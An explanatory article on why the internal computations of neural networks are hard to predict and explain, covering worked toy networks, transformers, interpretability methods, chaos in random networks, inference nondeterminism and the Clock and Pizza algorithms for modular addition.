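# Why the internal reasoning of large neural networks is hard to predict and explain

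## How a neural network computes, and what it means to predict or explain one

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, image classifiers, and programs that play Go all use neural networks. A person can inspect every number in a network at every step of its calculation, which uses little beyond multiplication and addition. Yet the people who train large networks often cannot predict how one will respond to a new input, or explain its response afterwards. Interpretability researchers study this problem, and their position is unusual in science because they have complete access to what they study but still understand fairly little of it.

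### A network small enough to work by hand

A small neural network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results to its own constant, the bias, and outputs a simple function of the total. A common choice of function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the total if it is above zero and zero otherwise. A neuron's output for a particular input to the network is called its activation.

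Suppose the two hidden neurons, A and B, each receive both inputs with weights of 1. A has a bias of 0 and B has a bias of −1. The output unit multiplies A's activation by 1 and B's by −2, then adds the results. To keep the arithmetic short, it passes the total on unchanged. Each input is either 0 or 1, which gives four cases.

| Inputs | Activation of A | Activation of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
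| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. Neither hidden neuron computes this alone. A adds the inputs, B is active only when both are on, and the output unit subtracts twice B from A. If the weight from B to the output changes from −2 to −1, the last row becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and the network outputs 1 when at least one input is on. If that weight is 0, the network outputs the number of inputs that are on. B's incoming weights and activations are identical in all three networks, so recording B on every possible input would not reveal which network it belonged to.

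A network is relational in this sense: a unit's role depends on its connections to other units, and the unit taken alone does not settle it. (The phrase "relation network" also names a few particular architectures that compare pairs of objects, which are a separate subject.)

Larger networks arrange their units in layers. In a dense layer, every unit has a connection from every unit in the layer before, so the number of weights is the number of units in one layer times the number in the other. Connecting a thousand units to a thousand units takes a million weights. Adding layers multiplies the number of routes by which an input can affect an output. With three hidden layers of a thousand units each, a billion routes lead from any one input to any one output. Large language models can have billions or even trillions of parameters (weights and biases), according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language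 Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

The bend in the ReLU adds to the difficulty. A neuron whose total falls below zero outputs zero, so its outgoing weights have no effect for that input, and the connections that matter change from one input to the next. The small network has three regimes (neither hidden neuron active, A alone, or both), and within each the output follows a linear formula. A network with 300 hidden neurons has 2^300 conceivable on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. The weights rule out most of them, but a network with many inputs still has far too many left to check one by one.

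### Where the weights come from

A person who already knew the desired answer chose the weights in the small network. In a large network, training sets the weights, starting from random values. The standard method is back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described as repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the difference between the actual output and the desired one. For each weight, the procedure calculates how this error would change if the weight changed slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

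Suppose we train the version of the small network that outputs 1 when at least one input is on, using an example that requires 0 when both are on. The network outputs 1, which is too high by 1. If the error is half the squared difference, the slope for each weight into the output is this excess times the activation that the weight multiplies, which gives 2 for the weight from A and 1 for the weight from B. A step of one-tenth of the slope changes those weights to 0.8 and −1.1, and the output falls to 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.5. (Full training would adjust the weights into A and B as well.) The output for inputs 1 and 0, which was correct at 1, also falls to 0.8 because it depends on the same weight from A. Correcting one example disturbs others, so training has to go through the whole set many times until the adjustments roughly balance. No one chooses the final value of a weight, which is a compromise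 among all the examples.

The basic training task for a language model is to predict the next word of a passage, trillions of times over. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". Quanta makes the same point by comparing researchers to a gardener watching a tomato plant.

### Hinton's family trees

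An early network shows what training can put into the weights, and it is small enough to describe completely. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained it on facts from two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Every fact has the form person, relationship, person. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", the network should activate the output units for both of Colin's aunts. Its 24 input units for people feed one group of six units, and its 12 input units for relationships feed another. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. The network has 90 units and, excluding biases, 576 connections.

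Hinton gave each person a separate input unit, making every pair of people equally dissimilar at the input, so any similarity between people inside the network had to come from the facts about how they were related. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the network answered all 100 correctly. Hinton trained it twice from different random starting weights and tested it on the four held-out facts; one run got all four right and the other got three. Four test cases are thin evidence about accuracy. The more lasting result is what the six units that receive the first person's identity came to encode. One separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appears in the input. No unit encoded sex, which Hinton thought was probably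 because each relationship term already determines the sex of the answer.

These six units hold a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity across several units stands for each person, and each unit takes part in representing many people. In a local representation, each unit stands for one person or thing. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes local representations as easy to understand because the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge. Distributed patterns were already common in 1986, but researchers usually picked them by hand or at random. Hinton's advance was to let the network find its own. Sharing units helps the network generalise, because a weight change that records a fact about one person also affects the network's answers about everyone with a similar pattern. It also makes the network harder to understand,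 because no single weight holds the fact that Colin has two aunts.

A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as "belongs to the oldest generation" or "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues accept a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of the property and changing the activation changes the related behaviour. Hinton was also cautious about such labels, and suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of claiming that its activity means "old". This avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means. In the family network, a feature sometimes lines up with one unit, but this isn't guaranteed in general. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity.

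### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the model's components have added so far. Barez and colleagues call this property central to interpretability work, because it allows researchers to split a model's computation into separate contributions. These contributions are not independent, however, because each component computes its own from the sum of the earlier ones.

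Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. The first, attention heads, moves information between tokens. A head computes two short vectors for each token, a query and a key, and multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score for the pair. It then turns each token's scores into shares that sum to 1; scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head adds a mixture of information from the tokens, in those proportions, to the token's residual stream. In "the cat that chased the dogs was tired", a head might give "was" a large share of information from "cat", several words earlier. In a model that writes from left to right, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens involves about half a million pair scores for every head in every layer. The stored weights determine how the head computes queries and keys, but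 the head computes the scores anew for each text.

The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which contains the transformer's neurons. It is a dense network like the small one worked by hand, and it handles one token's vector at a time. If the residual stream has 1,000 numbers per token and the MLP has 4,000 neurons, the connections into and out of those neurons have 8 million weights in that layer alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

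### Running, predicting and explaining

"How does this network work?" can be a request for several different things. Someone may want to run it, that is, to reproduce the output by doing the calculation. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and the input can do that, and will get the same result apart from rounding. (A language model's written answers can still vary, because the program usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, but the probabilities themselves come out the same.)

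Predicting a network means stating its output, or some property of the output, without doing the calculation. The rule "1 when exactly one input is on" predicts the small network for all four cases in the table, but it doesn't cover other inputs, such as 3 and 0, which give an output of −1. A better rule, which covers every possible input, is that the output is zero when the sum of the inputs is below zero, rises as the sum goes from 0 to 1, and falls after that. Finding this rule took some thought, even with all eight parameters visible.

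An explanation such as "A adds up the inputs, and B cancels A when both are on" lets a person work out what would happen without B, or with a weaker connection from B. Explanation and prediction often go together, but a person can have one without the other. A user who has asked a language model the same kind of question a thousand times may predict the next answer well and have no idea how the model produces it. An explanation that someone fits to a single answer after the fact may sound convincing but not help predict the next one.

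Anyone with access to every weight can run the network. For the small network, they can also learn to predict and explain its outputs fairly quickly, because there are only four possible inputs. This soon becomes impossible as networks grow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, too many to tabulate, and the weights have no labels that would suggest a shorter rule. Quanta describes the parameters and activations together as a wealth of data that any neuroscientist would envy, but adds that the numbers do not amount to an explanation and are little use for predicting replies to new prompts. Hinton saw this difficulty in his 576 connections. He wrote that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of a very large number of statistical "laws" if they needed heavy computation to find out what those laws predicted.

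The phrase "black box" is therefore misleading. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, says in Harvard's *A beautiful puzzle* that he thinks of "a glass box" instead, with all the weights visible and their meaning still unknown. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to complexity: researchers can record every weight, activation and training step, but the parts interact in nonlinear and high-dimensional ways. They are still optimistic, because simple empirical laws already capture some aggregate quantities, such as average performance on test data. The theory they expect would describe coarse statistics and leave out most of the detail. Such a law can forecast how well a larger model will score on average, but not what it will write in reply to a particular prompt, which is usually what a worried user or regulator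 wants to know.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a setting in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot execute them. The paper likens this task to reading a program rather than observing a computation. Weights are harder to read than a typical program, however, because programmers normally choose variable names and structure with a reader in mind, and training does not.

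### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it studies the network's internals (neurons, features, attention heads, weights) and makes causal claims that it tests by intervening. For example, a researcher can often train a simple classifier to detect from a model's activations whether a text is in French. This does not meet the second condition, because it shows that the information is present without showing that the model uses it. Successful work often identifies a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour.

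The two basic interventions are ablation and patching. Ablation removes an internal value, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and patching replaces it with the value from a different input. The rest of the calculation then proceeds as normal, and the researcher measures the change in the output. In the small network, setting B to zero raises the output from 0 to 2 when both inputs are on and changes nothing when only one is on. This is good evidence that B's function is to cancel A when both inputs are on. Setting A to zero when both inputs are on gives −2, which the intact network never produces from inputs of 0 or 1, so that experiment examines a state that would not otherwise occur. Ablation can also mislead in large networks. Quanta reports that models can contain many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and that when researchers switch off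 one part, others sometimes take over its function. Hinton saw a mild form of duplication in 1986. He shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret, and as a side effect, two units sometimes developed nearly the same weights, each at half strength. Ablating one such unit would show only half of the pair's effect.

Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, report mixed progress. Researchers can now extract millions of features from large models, find circuits for particular tasks and change behaviour by editing activations. But a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, so long answers remain largely unexplained. Some methods also need a lot of computation. Training one of the more detailed tools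 on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and Barez and colleagues consider doing the same for frontier models intractable for now. Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for a complete causal account of a model or for partial knowledge that supports monitoring or control. Neither group has an agreed way to score explanations, and Barez and colleagues call evaluation, together with safety benchmarks, the field's most pressing open problem. They also note that much of the work assumes that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, which remains largely untested.

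## Random networks, where more or stronger connections can bring chaos

The simplest explanation of why neural networks are hard to predict is that they have so many connections. Random networks offer a clean test of this explanation. Their connections are drawn at random, without training or design, so their behavior must come from the number and strength of those connections. The theory of such networks is older than modern deep learning, and part of it comes from ecology.

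### May's criterion

In 1972 Robert May asked whether a large ecosystem with random interactions would be stable. His model has S parts, which could be species or anything else that interacts. Each part, left alone, returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Any two parts interact with probability C, the connectance. The effect of one part on another is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size s, measured relative to the rate at which a part recovers by itself. For large S, small disturbances almost certainly die away if

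s × √(SC) < 1

and some almost certainly grow if the left side is above 1.

Each part receives influences from about SC others. Because their signs are random, these influences partly cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of their number. Roughly, the system is stable as long as this total is too weak to overcome each part's own recovery.

In a system of 1,000 parts with a connection strength of 0.05, a C of 0.1 means each part receives about 100 influences. The square root of 100 is 10, and 10 times 0.05 is 0.5, so the system is stable. If C rises to 0.5, each part receives about 500 influences of the same strength, and the product rises to about 1.12, which makes the system unstable. Weakening each connection to 0.04 lowers the product to about 0.89, so the system is stable again even with the extra connections.

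The pattern of connections also matters. May compared systems of 12 species with roughly the same number of links. Almost none were stable when links could join any two species, but 35% were stable when links stayed within three separate groups of four. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, which extends May's results, proves that networks of predators and prey can be arbitrarily large and still stable if each pair is tightly coupled. Ecosystems and trained neural networks are not random draws, so the criterion does not apply to them directly.

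Instability also does not imply unpredictability. May's criterion determines only whether a small disturbance grows at first. The disturbance might then carry the system to a different equilibrium, or into a regular cycle that is easy to forecast.

### The gain of a random neural network

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, worked out what happens beyond the threshold for a network of N units with random connections. In the standard version of their model, every unit influences every other, and the activations change continuously over time. A typical weight has size g/√N, where g is called the gain. Dividing by √N keeps the total input to each unit about the same size however large the network is. In May's notation, S is N, C is 1 and s is g/√N, so s√(SC) is g.

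The critical gain is 1. Activity dies out below it and becomes chaotic above it, which means that it never settles down and that two runs from almost identical starting points move apart exponentially. The rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive one is the usual sign of chaos. If the gap between two runs doubles every second, an error of one part in ten billion grows to the size of the signal in about 33 seconds, and measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about three seconds. Long forecasts therefore need impossibly precise measurements, even though the network is deterministic.

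Whether a network becomes chaotic depends on its gain, not on its number of connections. A network with a million units and a gain of 0.9 has a trillion connections and goes silent, while one with 1,000 units and a gain of 1.5 is chaotic. For gains above 1, *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) derives that the chaos is "extensive", meaning that a network twice as large has about twice as many dimensions of chaotic activity. The threshold also depends on how the units respond. Kadmon and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks*, found that if a unit's response rises sharply near its firing threshold, a very large network can fluctuate chaotically even at small gain.

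The 1988 theory also predicts the statistics of the chaotic activity, such as how quickly a unit's present value stops resembling its past values. This is possible because the individual weights average out in a very large network. A short calculation therefore gives the units' typical behaviour, even though nobody can forecast a single unit far ahead in the chaotic phase.

### Depth in place of time

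The networks in most AI systems pass a signal through a fixed number of layers. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, showed that these layers can be treated as steps in time. They gave each layer random weights, scaled by its width as in the 1988 model, and studied how the distance between two nearly identical inputs changes from layer to layer. This depends on a stretch factor, the average amount by which one layer multiplies the squared distance.

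If the factor is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and the signals from the two inputs become more alike at each layer. With a factor of 0.8, the squared distance between them shrinks about 70,000-fold over 50 layers, so the output hardly depends on which input the network received. If the factor is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. With a factor of 1.2, the squared distance grows about 9,000-fold over 50 layers, as long as it stays small compared with the signals. When Poole and colleagues fed a circle of inputs into networks with large weights, the circle became increasingly tangled with depth. They call this "transient chaos" because the signal passes through only a finite number of layers.

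The same factor also affects training, because it governs how slopes grow or shrink as back-propagation sends them backwards through the network. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) found in *Deep Information Propagation* that the slopes shrink towards zero in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase, so the early layers get either no usable signal or an unstable one. Signals travel far in both directions only near the boundary between the phases. In the ordered phase, a difference between two inputs fades over a characteristic number of layers, equal to −1 divided by the natural logarithm of the stretch factor. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and training worked up to a depth of about six times this number. A stretch factor of 0.9 therefore allows about 57 layers, and 0.98 about 300.

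The theory uses the spread of the weights and the spread of the biases to predict, before training starts, whether a network can learn. It does not predict what the network will learn or how it will respond to a particular input. Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain why the multiple was six. Their theory also covers only plain, fully connected layers and leaves out units like the ReLU, whose output has no upper limit.

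### What changes in a trained transformer

A trained transformer is far from this setting because its weights are no longer random and it has residual connections and normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the next component reads it. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured how each component of a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters affects a tiny change in its input. The attention layers and the MLPs can both amplify the change, and normalisation counteracts the growth. The residual stream, to which each layer only adds, still carries the change forward. Overall, the change grew in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones.

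Jaca and colleagues then had the model generate text from prompts whose vectors they had shifted very slightly, always picking the most likely token. The shifted and unshifted runs usually produced the same tokens for a while, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, the texts diverged quickly. The paper uses the term "chaos" loosely for this, since in textbook chaos the gap grows smoothly and exponentially. Jaca and colleagues report that exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly because the divergence came in jumps.

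Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, saw similar jumpiness at a much smaller scale. They nudged the inputs of two models, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters, by amounts close to the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. Most nudges left the final internal state unchanged, but a few made it jump. Much larger nudges had the smooth effects that calculus predicts. The jumps were small in absolute terms and mattered mainly when the model's top two tokens were almost tied. Islam and colleagues created such a tie by adjusting the input for "The capital of France is" until two tokens scored nearly the same. The higher-scoring token then differed between about 16% of neighbouring points on a microscopic grid. They suggest that this instability explains many failures in systems of several cooperating models, but they did not test that.

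### One question, eighty answers

Rounding errors of this size arise in everyday use. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 is rounded to 1,250, which loses 3.4. Adding 23.4 to another small number first might have preserved it.

The effect is visible at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued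 with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

The team found that the same request can get different answers mainly because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service. The software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Many people had blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish their work in a different order each time, but the team ruled this out as the main cause because an identical set of requests always gave identical results.

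The fix was to rewrite the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the method slowed SGLang, a program for serving language models, by about 34% on average. The method does not guarantee the same answer on different types of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

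A single changed token matters so much because the model computes each new token from all the text before it. Once "Queens" is in the text, attention heads can use its key when computing every later token, so it can shift all the scores that follow. Most of these shifts are too small to change which token scores highest, but some will change it where the top scores are nearly tied, adding another difference to the text. The model has no step that would bring the two answers back together.

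Longer answers give rounding more chances to flip a token. If rounding flips one token in every thousand on average, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no flips, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance. This fits the results in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), who ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With the common low-precision number format, scores on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, diverged on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished. This is compatible with the finding by Islam and colleagues that higher precision moves the jumps to smaller scales without removing them, because finer rounding changes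 the outcome of fewer near-ties between tokens.

How far a rounding error spreads also depends on the state the model is in. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a loop in which a model's next input is the average of all the tokens it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Some settings make this loop repeat a fixed phrase, and others make it chaotic. In the smallest model, changing only the batch layout altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 out of 192 repeating ones. Jones notes that the loop differs from ordinary text generation, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often a chatbot is in a sensitive state.

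### Wolfram's claim that there is no shortcut

Anyone who controls the batch size and the chip can reproduce a model's answer exactly, so rounding alone doesn't make language models unpredictable in principle. The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes the stronger claim that, for some processes, no method can find the outcome much faster than running them step by step. He calls these processes computationally irreducible. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule. In one of them, Rule 30, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, yet the pattern looks random. Unlike chaos, irreducibility would limit prediction even if a person knew the starting point perfectly.

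In essays since 2023, Wolfram has applied his idea of computational irreducibility to neural networks. He argues that training finds a computation that works, out of a vast number of possible ones, and that nothing pushes it towards one a person could summarise. He allows for "pockets" of reducibility, where a shortcut exists. If he is right, much of what a network does has no explanation much shorter than the full calculation.

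A method that predicts a trained network's behaviour on new inputs with much less computation than running it would count against the claim. Such methods exist for coarse properties. Schoenholz and colleagues forecast which networks would train, and Simon and colleagues point to rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, so engineers need not search for them again at full size. Wolfram could treat both as pockets of reducibility. Jones's forecasts come closer to individual behaviour. Near certain transitions, the loop lingers around a phrase it is about to stop repeating, and Jones calculated in advance how long it would linger. The forecast was within one step in 42 of 48 cases, and all six misses came from a single transition. But the method needs detailed measurements of the model near each transition, so it is only a partial shortcut.

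The claim is also hard to prove, because there may be a shortcut that nobody has found yet. Complexity theorists have proved that some versions of the search for a circuit are intractable in the worst case, but a short explanation could exist even if it is hard to find.

For language models, a shortcut should arguably be judged by how many prompts it covers rather than by its speed. Running a model on one prompt takes seconds, but nobody can run it on every prompt. A rule such as "this model never reveals a password that it was told to keep secret" would be valuable even if it took a year to establish, because it would cover more prompts than anyone could try. The version of irreducibility that matters for safety is therefore that no such rules exist for large trained networks. The claim that no trained network of any size has a short description is much easier to refute, since one network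 whose whole method fits on a page would be enough.

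## A small network that adds numbers, understood almost completely

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose method nearly meets that standard. The network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so totals wrap round to 0 at 113, much as hours wrap round at 12. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and more than 200,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs without specifying a method for adding.

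### How the network adds

The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. The angles add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so 7 becomes (−0.87, −0.5) and 8 becomes (−0.5, −0.87). To add two angles x and y in this form, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

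cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 7 and 8, the first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the sum's angle. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

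The identities require the network to multiply one input by another. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens. Two of the four heads compute these products, the other two mainly amplify the input signal, and the neurons complete the calculation.

With 113 numbers on the circle, each step from one number to the next is only about 3 degrees, so the closest wrong answers score 0.998 and the right one scores 1. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps instead of one. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and an answer that is too high by 1 scores about −2.

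### How the researchers checked the account

Nanda and colleagues first found the five frequencies by breaking the weights and activations down into waves. A frequency is how many steps around a circle a number moves when it increases by 1. Five waves, one per frequency, account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency.

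They then altered parts of the network and measured the effect on its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five frequencies cut it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

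The parts the account leaves out therefore seem to be mostly noise that slightly harms the network's performance. This is much stronger evidence than most interpretability research can offer, but getting it took a lot of manual work on a task mathematicians already understood.

### Progress measures and the sudden jump in accuracy

Early in training, the network answered its training examples perfectly but did badly on new pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

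Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies are kept in its scores. Excluded loss is its error on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that has memorised its examples, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, but it should make a network that adds by rotating circles fail.

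For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about epoch 9,400, its ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and new pairs, but the excluded loss was rising and the restricted loss had begun to fall, so the network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the algorithm. The jump came in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised. The cause appears to be weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that Hinton also used, which favours whichever solution works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the jump never came.

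Tests of the network's answers alone would have shown no change for 8,000 epochs, while the measures showed the new ability forming. But Nanda and colleagues learned which frequencies to track by taking the finished network apart, so this warning was available only in hindsight. They also measured how far the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, which didn't require knowing the frequencies beforehand, but this rose sharply only during the final phase. They acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

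### The Clock and the Pizza

A different network may solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small network on addition modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other had constant attention, meaning its heads gave every token the same weight regardless of the input. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The standard network added angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The network with constant attention had no easy way to multiply its inputs, and it learned what they call the Pizza algorithm.

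The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies inside the circle in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each other total has its own line. The network only needs to find which line the midpoint is closest to, which is the same as finding which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in. It can do this with absolute values, which are the same for a point and its opposite, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later showed how the neurons work together. Each computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate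 an integral that gives the required result.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre. On the clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause a similar problem. The network compensates by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. As expected from this explanation, accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the two inputs. In the Clock network, accuracy did not depend on the difference.

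Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between constant and normal. The Clock algorithm became dominant above a certain level of attention, and that level was higher for wider networks. The attention setting and the width are therefore often enough to predict which of the two algorithms a network will learn. Many networks learned neither, though. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task placed their numbers on clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but judging by these counts, it may describe the networks that researchers chose to study better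 than it describes all the networks that solve the task.

The two algorithms are also easy to confuse. For a single circle of the Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in scores, compared with 99% for the Pizza formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each algorithm and found that either algorithm's waves explained 81% of the variation in the other's scores. A researcher who considered only the Clock could therefore have mistaken a Pizza network for a slightly noisy Clock. A more reliable test is whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs, which happens only in the Pizza.

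### One algorithm or several

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different depends on how much detail a description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The numbers 59 and 113 are prime, so they have no smaller factors to use as divisors, but groups of neurons can do something similar. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons with frequency 15 responded to numbers about 4 apart, because 59 divided by 15 is 3.93. Each group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one. The paper found the same pattern in a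 Clock network, but acknowledges that the two differ in low-level details.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also disputes the division. A pair of positions on a circle corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the answer is also a position on a circle. On this view, the networks share one map from the torus to the circle and differ in the intermediate steps. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows that the waves need not be smooth. It proves that idealised networks built from square waves, which switch abruptly between two values, solve the task almost surely as the number of neurons grows without limit.

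These accounts are compatible with the experiments of Zhong and colleagues. The abstract description covers more networks, but the detailed one is needed to predict that a Pizza network with a single circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers. An explanation at one level can therefore be correct and still leave out a failure that someone cares about. These accounts each concern a different network or level of detail, but several explanations can also fit the same trained network at the same level.

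### Whether large networks have a short explanation

The addition network has a short explanation partly because addition has one. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that networks that do more complicated things will not have short explanations. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. But nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Any short list leaves out many rules that each matter little but together matter a lot.

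Much knowledge of the world is like this. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. Such facts do not follow from a general principle, so a network that knows them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording also report that engineers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. Even the compressed networks made no sense to people.

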